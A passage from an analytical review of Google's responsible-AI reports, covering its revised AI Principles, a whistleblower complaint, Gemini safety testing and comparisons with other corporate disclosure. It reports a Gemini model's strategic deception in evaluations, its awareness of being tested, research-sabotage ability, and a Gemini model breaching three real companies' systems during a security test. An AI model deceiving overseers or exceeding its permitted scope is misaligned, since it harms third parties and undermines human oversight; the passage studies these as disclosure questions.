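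Manfra and Godfrey wrote that Google "invited" Coalfire to do the assessment, and neither company published the price. Coalfire sells AI risk assessments and advertised them at the end of its article. More than two years after the assessment, Coalfire (2026) announced that it would integrate its compliance software with Google Cloud's. That deal came too late to prove that the assessment was biased, but it is relevant to weighing the rating.

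### Two failures of 2024 that the edition leaves out

In February 2024 Google stopped the Gemini app from generating images of people. The app had produced historically inaccurate pictures, including some that showed Nazi-era German soldiers as people of colour. Google explained that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense.

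Three months later Google introduced AI Overviews, AI-written summaries at the top of search results, to users across the United States. Some advised people to put glue on pizza or eat rocks. Google defended the feature's overall accuracy but restricted when the summaries appeared and reduced their reliance on satire and user posts.

Both failures happened in the year the report covers, but Google mentioned neither in it. Google had discussed them publicly at the time, so it was not hiding them, and it may have thought a short report on methods was the wrong place to return to them. But the omission weakens several claims in the report. Google wrote that it had "mature incident management and crisis response capabilities" and could fix problems rapidly, but gave no example. Its decision to switch off images of people would have been an obvious one.

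Google had reported in the 2022 edition that its image generator tended to show people with lighter skin, and in the 2023 edition that it would allow images of photorealistic people after strict testing. The image failure in 2024 was a different kind of error, caused by an attempt to avoid the earlier bias. Readers of those editions could have expected to learn what the testing had covered and why it had not caught the problem.

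AI Overviews would also have been an instructive case. The edition promotes a new benchmark, FACTS Grounding, which measures how closely a model's answer follows the source material it receives. The advice to eat rocks in AI Overviews came from a satirical article. A model could summarize such an article faithfully, and so do well on the benchmark, while still giving dangerous advice.

Readers could not have answered these questions from the ISO certificates. The Gemini app received its certificate ten months after the image failure, and Google does not list Search, which displays AI Overviews, as certified.

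### The AI Principles without the ruled-out areas

Google's 2025 *AI Principles* replaces the seven objectives of 2018 with three headings (bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress) and omits the four areas that the 2018 version ruled out.

The central change to how Google decides about harm is that in 2025 it removed its bans on weapons, surveillance and technologies that violate human rights, which had applied however large the benefits were. Since 2018 Google had also weighed benefits against risks, both as part of its first objective and as an exception to its ban on harmful technologies. It kept this balancing test, and every decision now depends on it, whatever the technology is for.

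Google kept some of its older commitments. The new text still covers testing, privacy, unfair bias and scientific method, so reviewers could still turn down a credit-scoring product for the reason Google Cloud's committees gave in 2019. It also still mentions international law and human rights, but in a weaker position, after "user goals" and "social responsibility" in a list of things that Google's human oversight and other checks should align with. The text does not specify which should prevail if a user's goal conflicts with someone else's rights.

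In the blog post, Google wrote that it was updating the Principles "to focus on three core tenets" and did not mention the bans it had removed. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, established the change by comparing the page with earlier screenshots. When they asked for comment, a Google spokesperson referred them to the blog post. The report mentions "updated AI Principles" but not what Google had taken out. Google had at least given notice in its 2023 update, where it printed the list, that "this list may evolve".

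In the post, Google gave two main reasons for the change. The first was that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and bodies such as the G7 and ISO had since developed common standards to guide it. The second was global competition for leadership in AI, in which Google believed that democracies should lead and that companies should work with like-minded governments to protect people and support national security. Google promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, which is firmer wording than in the Principles themselves. It also said it would consider whether a project needed custom development or relied on widely available technology. *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), an AFP report in Fortune, noted that the change came weeks after Pichai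 attended President Trump's inauguration, though timing alone cannot show that politics caused it.

Human rights organisations objected within days. Amnesty International's *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025) called the change a dangerous precedent. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) described what remained as "an almost meaningless reference to human rights". Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) argued that some uses of AI are too risky to allow, and that voluntary rules cannot replace law because a company can drop its own red lines.

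The Human Rights Watch headline overstates the case, because Google had removed a ban and declared its support for national security work without announcing any weapon. The organisation also described the old ban on surveillance as broader than it was. But Google's reasons do not address its practical point that employees could cite the old Principles when they objected to a project, even if outsiders could not tell how strictly Google followed them. An employee who objects now has to argue that Google weighed the benefits and risks wrongly, probably against managers who know more about both.

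Google's first reason is also weaker than it looks, because common standards can replace company rules only if they address the same issues, and ISO/IEC 42001 does not define which uses of AI are unacceptable. Less than a year earlier, Manfra and Godfrey had advised other companies to adopt AI principles that "explicitly outline use cases that fall out of scope". Google cited Coalfire's "mature" rating on the same day it withdrew the version of the Principles that Coalfire had praised.

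### What the change does to the yearly report

Google began the series to show how it was applying a published set of rules, and readers could compare the reports with those rules. Suppose an outsider had learned in 2019 that Google was building software to choose targets for an armed force. Whether Google had broken its rules would have depended only on whether the software's principal purpose was to injure people. Under the 2025 Principles, the same outsider would have to dispute Google's judgement about benefits and risks, and the annual report does not disclose how Google reaches such judgements.

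The report covers 2024, when the bans on the four areas still applied, but Google described its work only in terms of the new Principles. It did not report whether any project that year had come close to the old limits, or explain what had happened to the surveillance guidelines it was piloting in 2022, which interpreted one of the removed bans.

Removing the weapons ban may have had little effect on the content of Google's reports, because the refusals published in earlier editions were based on bias, deepfakes and other misuse, and none applied the ban. But the ban gave journalists and employees a fixed standard for judging Google's conduct, even when the company volunteered nothing. According to Fortune (2026), Google has since followed OpenAI and xAI in agreeing to the use of its Gemini models inside the US military, and critics of that agreement can no longer judge it against the old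 list of prohibited uses.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

In August 2025, a former employee used the old list in this way in a confidential complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. According to The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026), the complaint concerned events in July 2024. The Jerusalem Post also covered the complaint but relied on The Washington Post's account, so the public evidence comes from one newsroom's reading of the documents.

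Google's cloud division received a technical support request from an Israel Defense Forces email address. The sender's name matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology firm that the complaint describes as a military contractor. The sender wanted Gemini to identify drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers more reliably in aerial video. Google's staff made suggestions and ran internal tests, and after several messages the customer reported that the problem had resolved itself. The complaint also alleges that a Google employee copied on the request worked on the Israeli military's cloud account.

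The former employee argued that this work broke the bans on weapons and on surveillance that violates international norms, and that Google had misled investors because its federal filings included those policies. They described Google's internal AI ethics reviews as generally "robust" but said the company made an exception for Israel and Gaza.

Google denied breaking the Principles. It said it had answered a general question with standard help desk information, and that the account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI products, too little for any "meaningful" use. The Post noted that a separate Google service charges 15 cents a minute to track objects in video, after 1,000 free minutes. At that price, $200 a month would cover about 39 hours of footage, including the free minutes. That is enough to analyse many drone flights, though not to run a large military programme.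 The comparison is inexact because the request concerned Gemini, which has different prices.

The earlier version of Google's *AI Principles* gives Google's answer some support, because it told reviewers to consider the scale of a use and whether Google was providing a general-purpose or custom tool. A small customer with a question about a standard product would score low on both. But Google listed those factors for weighing its seven objectives, and stated the ruled-out areas separately, with no minimum level of spending. Google might have done better to argue that Gemini's principal purpose is not to injure people, though the resemblance to Project Maven, which also involved drone footage, would still have been awkward.

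The allegations remain untested. The SEC declined to comment, and a complaint does not automatically lead to an investigation. The Post found that the complaint linked the work to Gaza without citing specific evidence. Neither the Israeli military nor CloudEx responded to the Post's questions. Google had previously said that its work for Israel's government was not directed at sensitive or classified military tasks relevant to weapons or intelligence.

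The complaint came six months after the February 2025 edition, so Google could not have discussed it there. But the wider dispute was already public. In September 2024 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote to Google's global head of human rights and contrasted the surveillance commitment in the AI Principles with reports about the Israeli military's interest in Google's cloud and AI technology (EFF 2024). The edition does not mention Israel, the letter or any military customer.

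## The February 2026 report and the separate safety reports on Gemini models

Google published its next edition, a 16-page report, in February 2026. In the foreword, Laurie Richardson of Trust & Safety wrote that it "focuses in particular on agentic and frontier risks". Agentic risks come from software that acts on a user's behalf, for example by browsing websites or making purchases. The edition's most useful item on frontier risk is a link on page 4 to a separate 25-page report on tests of one model, Gemini 3 Pro.

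### Who approves a model

A year earlier, Google had written only that executives "with expertise in responsible AI" assessed products before launch. In 2026, it named Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves the release of new models. Applications built on those models go through central risk reviews and several smaller forums.

Naming the forum is an improvement, because journalists, regulators and employees now know which body to ask about. But Google did not disclose who sits on it, how it reaches decisions, or whether it has ever held a model back. The forum also belongs to the laboratory that builds the models, whereas the ATRC, which made the 2021 rule on large language models, was company-wide. Google did not mention the ATRC in this edition either.

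Google also described an AGI Futures Council. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could match people at most intellectual work. The council's members come from Google's senior management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet, and it makes recommendations to both. Its topics include spreading the benefits of AGI, technical safety and security, ambitious science projects, and national and international standards.

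A standing council like the AGI Futures Council has some value, because directors who have discussed loss of control there can't easily claim later that nobody raised it. But the council only advises, and Google published no list of its members, record of its meetings or recommendations. Google also didn't promise outside members or a published summary of discussions, both of which it had planned for the external council that collapsed in 2019.

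### Frontier risk and flood forecasts

By the same rule as for earlier editions, five passages in the February 2026 edition count as passages on frontier risk:

- a case study on Gemini 3, which names cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and explains what a Critical Capability Level (CCL) is
- a summary of DeepMind's April 2025 paper on AGI safety, which names attacks on critical infrastructure and AI systems that deceive their users
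- a description of a method for testing how well AI can carry out each phase of a cyberattack
- a paragraph on outside testing, covering risks "from cyber to harmful manipulation"
- a list of research priorities that includes CBRN risks, which barely qualifies

The 2025 edition had four, one of which also barely qualified, so the number has hardly changed. The share of the text that touches on frontier risk has changed more. By a rough count, it is now 14%, or about 850 of just under 6,000 words. In the 2025 edition it was 4.5%, or 10.5% if the whole page on AlphaFold 3 counts as being about danger. The share therefore tripled, or grew by about a third with that page included.

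None of the five passages gives a numerical test result. The closest they come to a result is Google's statement that it "ultimately deemed" Gemini 3 safe to deploy. In the same case study, Google mentioned its new CCL on harmful manipulation, which Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the previous September, but not how Gemini 3 scored on it.

Google gave more space to the benefits of AI than to its most serious dangers. Pages 8 to 11 cover science, health, flood forecasting and eye screening in about 1,300 words. Richardson justified this in the foreword by writing that responsibility "is not only about stopping bad outcomes". That is reasonable, since withholding a working flood warning would also do harm. But these are the only pages with outcome counts. Google reported that its forecasts triggered cash payments in Nigeria that let more than 3,250 households evacuate or secure their belongings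 before a flood, and that food insecurity fell by 90%. It also reported nearly a million AI-supported screenings for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness.

The eye-screening case is more complete than anything about Gemini in the edition, and it is a good model for how Google could write about its launches. It lists the evidence in order: a check of the model's accuracy on past cases, a large study of patients in India and Thailand, a European product certification, a study of costs, and clearances that local partners obtained from regulators.

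The report's figures on benefits also need careful reading. In the foreword, Google says it forecasts floods "for 700 million people", but on page 10 it says its system covers floods affecting more than 2 billion people in 150 countries. The figures may measure different things, such as the number of people living where forecasts are available and the number affected by serious floods, but Google does not explain the difference.

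### 350 exercises and no reviews

In 2025 Google's Content Adversarial Red Team, whose specialists try to misuse products on purpose, completed "over 350 exercises". The previous edition reported more than 150, but that is probably a running total since the team began, because Google printed it on a page of results "to date" without a starting date. The two figures may therefore not show how much the team's annual work grew.

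Readers can't calculate the growth because Google did not publish a figure for 2024 alone. If the team took two years to complete its first 150 exercises at an even pace, it did 75 in 2024, and the 2025 figure is more than four times as high. If it started in the middle of 2024, it was already doing 300 a year, and the increase is about 17%.

Even a reliable growth rate would measure only activity, and Google did not say what counts as an exercise, which might take an afternoon or a month. As in the 2025 edition, it did not report the number of weaknesses found or launch reviews conducted, and it gave no example of a project that reviewers refused.

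Outsiders can check some of the edition's other claims. Google wrote that Chrome asks for a person's confirmation before an AI agent makes a payment, posts on social media or uses a password, which any user with access to the feature can test. Google also claimed to embed markers of origin in "every synthetic output". The Gemini app can now check images and videos for Google's SynthID watermark, so an outsider could create a few hundred with Google's tools and count how many fail the check.

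### The tests of Gemini 3 Pro

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, published in November 2025, contains most of what the annual report lacks. Google tested the model in four areas of severe risk. It also tested for misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend), an area it calls exploratory. Most areas have an alert threshold below the critical capability level (CCL). A model that reaches this threshold could reach the CCL before the next assessment.

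| Risk area | Main test | Result | Google's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Question sets, and experts posing as attackers | Accurate answers, with too little detail or novelty to help attackers much | Below the alert threshold and the CCL |
| Cyberattacks | 12 hard hacking challenges, then 13 harder ones | 11 of 12, then 0 of 13 | Above the alert threshold, below the CCL |
| Harmful manipulation | Study of 610 people | More persuasive than flashcards on most measures, but no clear change from Gemini 2.5 Pro | Below the alert threshold and the CCL |
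| Machine learning research | Five tasks from RE-Bench, an outside benchmark | Better than Gemini 2.5 models | Far below the alert threshold |
| Misalignment | 11 tests of situational awareness, 4 of stealth | 3 of 11, and 1 of 4 | Below both CCLs |

**Cyberattacks.** Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of 75 attempts, a sensibly cautious rule because a real attacker could also keep trying. The model solved two of the eleven through unintended shortcuts, but Google's experts counted them because they concluded that it could probably have solved both properly. Gemini 3 Pro also had better tools than the earlier models, including web search, so the increase partly reflects easier test conditions.

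The result put the model above the alert threshold. Google then relied on 13 new challenges, each simulating a complete multi-stage attack, to show that the model was still below the CCL. The old test had become too easy, so Google was right to use a harder one. But it called the new results preliminary and published few details, so outsiders have little evidence on whether the model was below the CCL.

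A model reaches the critical capability level (CCL) for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks if it would help attackers with low or medium resources enough to increase expected harm "at severe scale". Experts tried to get useful help from the model and compared its answers with what they could find on the web. They found that the model mostly saved time. Outside testers found the same for chemical and biological weapons, and reported that people with less technical training got minimal and sometimes negative benefit. For radiological and nuclear risks, outside testers rated the potential for misuse as moderate, the second lowest of four levels.

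Google also considered a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories that tested, in a physical laboratory, whether language models help beginners in a biological threat scenario. This is the best kind of evidence on the list, because answering questions about virology is different from growing a virus. But the trial used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google gave no figures from it.

The CBRN judgement also depends on a change in method. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an earlier model, had reached the alert threshold, and at first Google could not rule out that it had reached the CCL. Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than Deep Think on one biology benchmark, Cloning Scenarios, yet Google placed it below the alert threshold. Google says this is because the September 2025 version of its framework assesses the extra harm a model could do in the real world, while earlier versions mainly assessed the model's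 abilities. The new approach may be better, but a reader who compares only the judgements will think the risk fell, without knowing that the method also changed.

To test Gemini 3 Pro for harmful manipulation, Google recruited 610 people in the United Kingdom. One group talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and given manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments. Google measured whether people changed their opinions and whether they would donate money or sign a petition. The chatbot was more effective than the flashcards on most measures, but Gemini 3 Pro was not clearly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often, even when it was not instructed to persuade.

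**Machine learning research.** Google tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could automate the work of Google's own AI researchers, because rapid automated progress could outpace human oversight. It used five research tasks from RE-Bench, which take people several hours of engineering. The model scored roughly twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two of the tasks and about the same on the other three. Outside testers found it better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, though it did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage.

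**Misalignment.** The stealth tests give the model a forbidden objective and check whether it can achieve it without raising suspicion. The situational awareness tests check whether it can work out facts about its own set-up and use them. Google set no formal criteria for accepting misalignment risk because research on it is still young. It also disclosed that the model's written reasoning sometimes showed that it knew it was in an artificial environment, a problem that affects every safety test. Google looked for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming and found none.

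The Gemini 3 Pro report does far better on all three questions than any edition of the yearly series. It defines the thresholds, describes the tests and gives results, some of them unwelcome. Outsiders still can't repeat the most important tests, and phrases such as "severe scale" leave a lot to the judgement of Google's experts.

### One finding and one sentence

In the February 2026 report, Google named some of its outside testers. It had given the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) early access to its models and obtained assessments from the independent evaluators Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. Google described the outcome in one sentence: "This external scrutiny validates that our models adhere to the safety practices" in the framework.

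The report on Gemini 3 Pro describes how outside testers put the model in situations where it could gain by deceiving people. They found that it showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts accepted that users might see such behaviour in rare real situations when the model acts as an agent, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or at understanding its situation.

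Both statements can be true, because Google's framework calls for testing and for a judgement about severe harm, and Google did both. But a reader who knows only the yearly report would take "validates" to mean that the testers found nothing troubling. The omission matters because the same edition has a page on AI agents that browse the web and make purchases for people, and Google's experts thought deceptive behaviour could appear in that kind of use. Adding a sentence with the finding and Google's reasons for discounting it would have been fairer to readers and still favourable to Google.

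The annual report's summary of the cyber tests has the same fault. It mentions only that Gemini 3 had better protection against cyber misuse, and leaves out that the model had passed an alert threshold for its own hacking ability.

Readers also cannot match the testers to their findings. Google named testers in the annual report without giving their separate findings, while in the Gemini 3 Pro report it gave findings but referred only to "third party evaluator(s)". A reader with questions about strategic deception therefore cannot tell which tester to ask.

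### From a missing model card to 217 pages

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, although it promoted the model as its most capable so far. About two weeks later, when the card was still missing, Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought Google had broken promises it made at the White House in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google said the March release was experimental, and it published a card later that spring.

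Google had also called Bard an experiment in 2023. The label is a weak reason for delaying safety information because it does not make a model less capable, though it may be a fair warning that the model is unfinished.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians repeated the accusation in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. This reply addressed whether Google had tested the model, but the letter's complaint was about when the public could read the results.

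Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August, explains the purpose of model cards and technical reports. A model card gives "essential information", including known limitations and safety performance, and Google may update it. A technical report is more like an academic paper and covers what the models can do. Neither is meant to set out the evidence on severe risks, which the Gemini 3 Pro report did in November.

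Google did not immediately make such reports routine. For the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, it ran the FSF tests but published only a short summary of the results. The review *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* criticized Google for reporting gains in machine learning research and misalignment tests without details. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, refers readers to the older model's card on several other points, such as known limitations and the approach to evaluation. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a page on ConductAtlas, which tracks company documents, the new model was again above the cyber alert threshold but below the CCL.

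Google DeepMind promised on its *Frontier Safety* web page to publish "full results" in safety reports and summaries in model cards, but in late July 2026 the page listed a report for only one model, Gemini 3 Pro. Google's policy is to make a new risk assessment when a model has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, so it can reasonably argue that a minor update may not need a 25-page report. But outsiders can't judge whether an update is minor if Google withholds the scores.

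The next full report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), was much longer. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, on 30 September 2026. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, an AFP story in The Standard, reported that Google would at first release the model only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts and was giving the US government early access. The safety report is dated October, and Dragan and Popa (2026) announced the company's approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on 13 October. The report seems to have followed the first release by up to two weeks, but this time only vetted users had the model in the meantime.

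The Argon report has 217 pages, nearly nine times as many as the one on Gemini 3 Pro. For each kind of misuse, it has separate sections on how an attack might happen, how close the model is to the CCL, and what independent testers found. Other chapters cover how well Google's safeguards resist attempts to get round them, how far AI has automated Google DeepMind's own research, and the risk of losing control of the model. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in its research, though some parts of the work are becoming automated.

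*Gemini 4 Argon*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the main conclusion from the report's summary. Google could not rule out that Argon, without protective measures, was "approaching" the CCLs for cyberattacks and for help with biological weapons. Nor could it rule this out for stealth and situational awareness, a "tracked" level in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, updated in April. Google wrote that it had put new measures in place.

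"Approaching" is softer than the designation Google had set out for Gemini 3 Pro, under which it treats a model as "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and protects it accordingly. Someone who read only the summary would struggle to tell which applied to Argon. Still, the conclusion is much less reassuring than any in the yearly series, and Google published it about its flagship model. Google explained the longer report by saying that managing the risks of fast-improving models requires "greater transparency and accountability to the public".

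thezvi welcomed the length but found parts of the report frustrating, because it often gave scores without enough context to interpret them. He also accused Google of changing the older model it used for comparison so that Argon always came out ahead, most clearly in the section on flattery of users. In the shorter model card, Google wrote that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", which is close to its wording about Gemma in the February 2025 edition. An outsider still doesn't know what the thresholds were.

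Google seems to be moving its frontier safety disclosure from the annual reports to reports on individual models. This makes sense because the risks vary by model and release. The annual report could still serve as a guide to the model reports for general readers, but only if Google includes their unwelcome findings.

### An incident between two editions

In September 2026, after a press report, Google confirmed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test in May. Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test, told Google about it at the end of July, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), which summarised The Wall Street Journal's reporting. Google did not disclose the incident publicly until the newspaper asked about it.

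The test took place three months after one yearly report and about nine months before the next is due. If Google had saved the news for the next report, readers would have waited more than six months after the company learned of it. A yearly report is the wrong way to warn people, so it would be unfair to criticise the series for that delay. Google says it notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

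Google argued that the breaches did not warrant public disclosure because they had caused no harm, and compared them to a "bug bounty", in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. It also said that the model had stopped each time it identified a system as real, which counts in its favour if true. But the comparison is poor, because companies with bug bounties invite such testing, and these three had not agreed to a test. Jack Cable, who runs an AI security company, objected that the underlying problem was models going beyond their limits and carrying out real attacks.

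A "no harm" rule also affects what outsiders conclude from a company's silence. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) noted that Google had been one of the few AI laboratories not to have disclosed a security lapse. For at least the last seven weeks of that period, Google knew about a lapse and had decided not to publish it.

A yearly report could give the number of times a model left its test environment, note which cases caused harm, and describe what Google changed afterwards. Readers could then compare yearly totals to see whether containment was improving, which they can't tell from one breach without harm. Google could also publish its rule for deciding which incidents to disclose at once. In February, Google described a closed environment for testing agents "without exposing the public web to potential harm", a specific claim that readers of the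 next edition can follow up. In Irregular's test, someone had left internet access open by mistake. Google was describing its own environment, so the incident does not contradict the claim, but it raises the question of whether Google holds outside testers to the same standard.

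## How the reports compare with counted, audited and independently graded disclosure

Companies were publishing voluntary reports about the harm they might cause long before Google wrote one about AI. Environmental reporting is the best-studied example, and researchers in that field have an advantage because they can often estimate what a company left out.

### Why voluntary reports are weak evidence

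Selective disclosure means publishing the flattering facts and holding back the rest, so that every statement is true but the overall impression is too favorable. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, Marquis and Toffel measured greenwashing, the environmental version, in 4,750 listed companies from 45 countries between 2004 and 2007.

The study used data from Trucost, a firm that estimates each company's pollution from the industries it works in, to calculate two ratios. The first is the share of a company's relevant pollutants for which it published worldwide figures. The second weights each pollutant by the damage it does. The score for selective disclosure is the first ratio minus the second.

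The worked example is a railway company with 27 pollutants. It publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%, and so looks very open. But those 22 cause only 51% of its environmental damage, which gives a score of 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30.

Google's 2023 edition similarly gives many activity counts and no outcome counts. Trucost could list the railway's pollutants and price their damage without the railway's help. But nobody can calculate Google's score, because there is no agreed list of what an AI company should count and outsiders can't estimate the numbers it withholds.

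The study found that firms that did more environmental damage disclosed less selectively, particularly in countries where they faced more scrutiny. Marquis and Toffel explain this by conspicuous firms' greater risk of getting caught. Google is also conspicuous, and its home country has a free press and many campaign groups, so by this reasoning it should be relatively careful, though scrutiny only deters omissions that someone can notice. Critics spotted the missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro within about two weeks because they expected every major model to have one, but they had no such expectation about refusal counts.

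Vagueness is a separate problem. In research they summarised in 2022, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues used a language model, ClimateBERT, to analyse 14,584 annual reports from 1,543 large companies. The model sorted climate commitments into specific ones, with a number that someone could later check, and non-specific ones, which the researchers called cheap talk. Between 2010 and 2020, commitments grew by nearly 20%, while cheap talk as a share of all commitments grew by almost 80%. An 80% increase would take a share of 30% to 54%.

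The researchers also compared companies' involvement in three voluntary climate initiatives:

- Support for the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), which recommended what companies should report, went with more cheap talk.
- Companies that investors pressed directly, through a group called Climate Action 100+, produced less of it.
- Setting targets through the Science Based Targets initiative made no statistically significant difference.

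These are associations, and companies with vague plans may be more eager to sign up to a framework. An earlier study by the same team, *Cheap talk and cherry-picking*, concluded that support for the TCFD was "mostly cheap talk". In an account for PRI, an investor network, the researchers said that many supporters rearranged information they already had and reported on the least demanding categories.

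Bingler and colleagues studied annual reports partly because companies have a stronger legal reason to be accurate in them than in sustainability reports. Google's AI reports are much closer to sustainability reports. Neither research team studied AI, so their findings are not direct evidence about Google, but they are a good reason to be skeptical of its reports at first.

### What a false statement can cost

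The case for trusting voluntary reports is that companies take a risk when they make public statements. Employees can contradict the statements, as Google's did over Bard, and critics can quote written rules back at the company. The former employee who complained to the securities regulator in 2025 could accuse Google of misleading investors only because the company had published its bans on weapons and surveillance.

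American consumer law adds to the risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims that would matter to consumers. In 2012 Google agreed to pay a $22.5 million penalty to settle FTC charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about whether it would track them with cookies. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it could seek this penalty because Google had already accepted a settlement over its social network Buzz in 2011.

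This gives readers a fair reason to believe Google's concrete claims. Inventing 350 red-teaming exercises would be foolish, because hundreds of employees could expose the lie. The law does much less to deter vague phrases such as "mature incident management", which nobody could easily prove false, and it rarely punishes silence. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to say little and to say it vaguely. The companies that Bingler and colleagues studied did make vaguer commitments over the decade, but they also made more of them.

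### Microsoft counts reviews but not refusals

Microsoft publishes the closest equivalent to Google's series. Its third report, *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), uses the four headings that Google adopted from the American risk framework in 2025 and adds a section on release decisions.

Microsoft requires a special review for what it calls Sensitive Uses, cases where an AI system could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Employees submitted more than 450 such cases between July 2025 and June 2026, and more than 1,900 since 2019. The latest total is nearly double the average of about 240 a year over the previous six years or so. Google's reports don't include the figures needed for this comparison.

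Microsoft also reported that more than 30% of the cases involved AI agents or similar autonomous systems, and nearly 30% were custom products for particular customers. Of the custom cases, nearly 21% were in healthcare and life sciences (about 28 cases) and 10% were in financial services (about 13). Separately, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features. Google last gave a total for its reviews in the 2023 edition.

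But Microsoft's section on release decisions doesn't give the number of refusals. Microsoft states that its rules forbid some deployments outright, but not how often reviewers applied them. The detailed case studies of reviewed products, such as the office agent Copilot Cowork and the health assistant Copilot Health, all end in a release. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that Microsoft has previously claimed to have declined to build and deploy specific AI applications. Like Google's story about credit scoring, this claim doesn't show how often the company refuses.

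Microsoft does better on what goes wrong after release. Its security response centre received over 11,000 submissions about AI in 2025, and more than 600 became full safety or security cases. Microsoft published the results by category, and the percentages add up to 100:

| Result of the case | Share |
|---|---|
| Not a vulnerability | 28.0% |
| Disclosure of information | 21.3% |
| Harm derived from AI | 13.0% |
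| Spoofing | 7.8% |
| Not a safety harm | 7.4% |
| Investigators could not reproduce it | 4.5% |
| Seven other categories | 18.0% |

About 40% of Microsoft's cases ended without a confirmed problem, and at least 78 involved some harm from AI. Microsoft did not describe how serious those harms were, but readers can still use these numbers next year to judge whether things have improved. Google claimed in its February 2025 edition to have mature incident management but gave no figures for it.

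The same report describes a fault that embarrassed Microsoft. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without being recorded in the log that customers rely on to see who opened what. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security records, found no evidence of harm to customers, and repaired the log, but still published the episode. When Google's own model breached three companies in May 2026, Google argued that the absence of harm made disclosure unnecessary. Microsoft may have had less choice because outsiders had found the fault, but its account is still useful to Copilot users.

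### Google already publishes outcomes for other work

Google lists dozens of reports on its website, some of them much more numerical than the early AI Principles updates. Its report on government requests for user information gives, by country and half-year, the number of requests, the number of accounts they covered, and the percentage of requests for which Google handed over some data. That percentage measures outcomes, because the remaining requests produced no data.

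YouTube's enforcement report is an even better comparison. Every quarter, Google publishes how many videos it removed and why, how many appeals it received, and how many removals it reversed.

Google could reasonably object that government requests for data are easier to count than AI project reviews. A request arrives in writing and Google either hands over data or doesn't, while an AI project may change in small ways over months of review. Refusing a government also makes Google look good, but refusing one of its own teams raises questions about what that team wanted to build.

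YouTube's moderators also make difficult judgements under loosely worded rules, and Google counts the results, which weakens the objection to counting AI decisions. Some AI decisions also have outcomes as clear-cut as that of an appeal. For example, Google Cloud's deal committee voted on customers' proposals for credit-scoring systems and presumably recorded its votes.

### What outside assurance looks like

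Google has published environmental reports for longer than AI reports. *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026) announced the latest on 30 June 2026. Eight days earlier, the accounting firm Ernst & Young had signed a short letter about some of the report's numbers.

Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* covers Alphabet's energy use, water use and greenhouse gas emissions for 2025. The accountants analysed the data, questioned the people responsible for it and looked at the systems that produce it. They were "not aware of any material modifications" that the figures needed. The accountants warn that this kind of review, which gives what they call limited assurance, is substantially weaker than a full examination and might miss things an examination would find.

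The figures are useful partly because some are unfavourable to Alphabet. Emissions from purchased energy were about 2.8 million tonnes under the market-based method, which gives Alphabet credit for its clean energy contracts, and about 15.1 million tonnes under the location-based method, which uses the average pollution of the local power grids. Both are legitimate measurements, and both are in the accountants' table, so a reader who doubts the lower figure can use the higher one. ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”* reported that operational emissions fell by 2% in 2025 while electricity consumption rose by 37%.

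Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) led with record electricity use, water use and emissions, all from Google's own published figures. Google also admitted that its climate goal "is getting harder" to reach. That is much franker than the one sentence about its outside testers in the February 2026 AI report.

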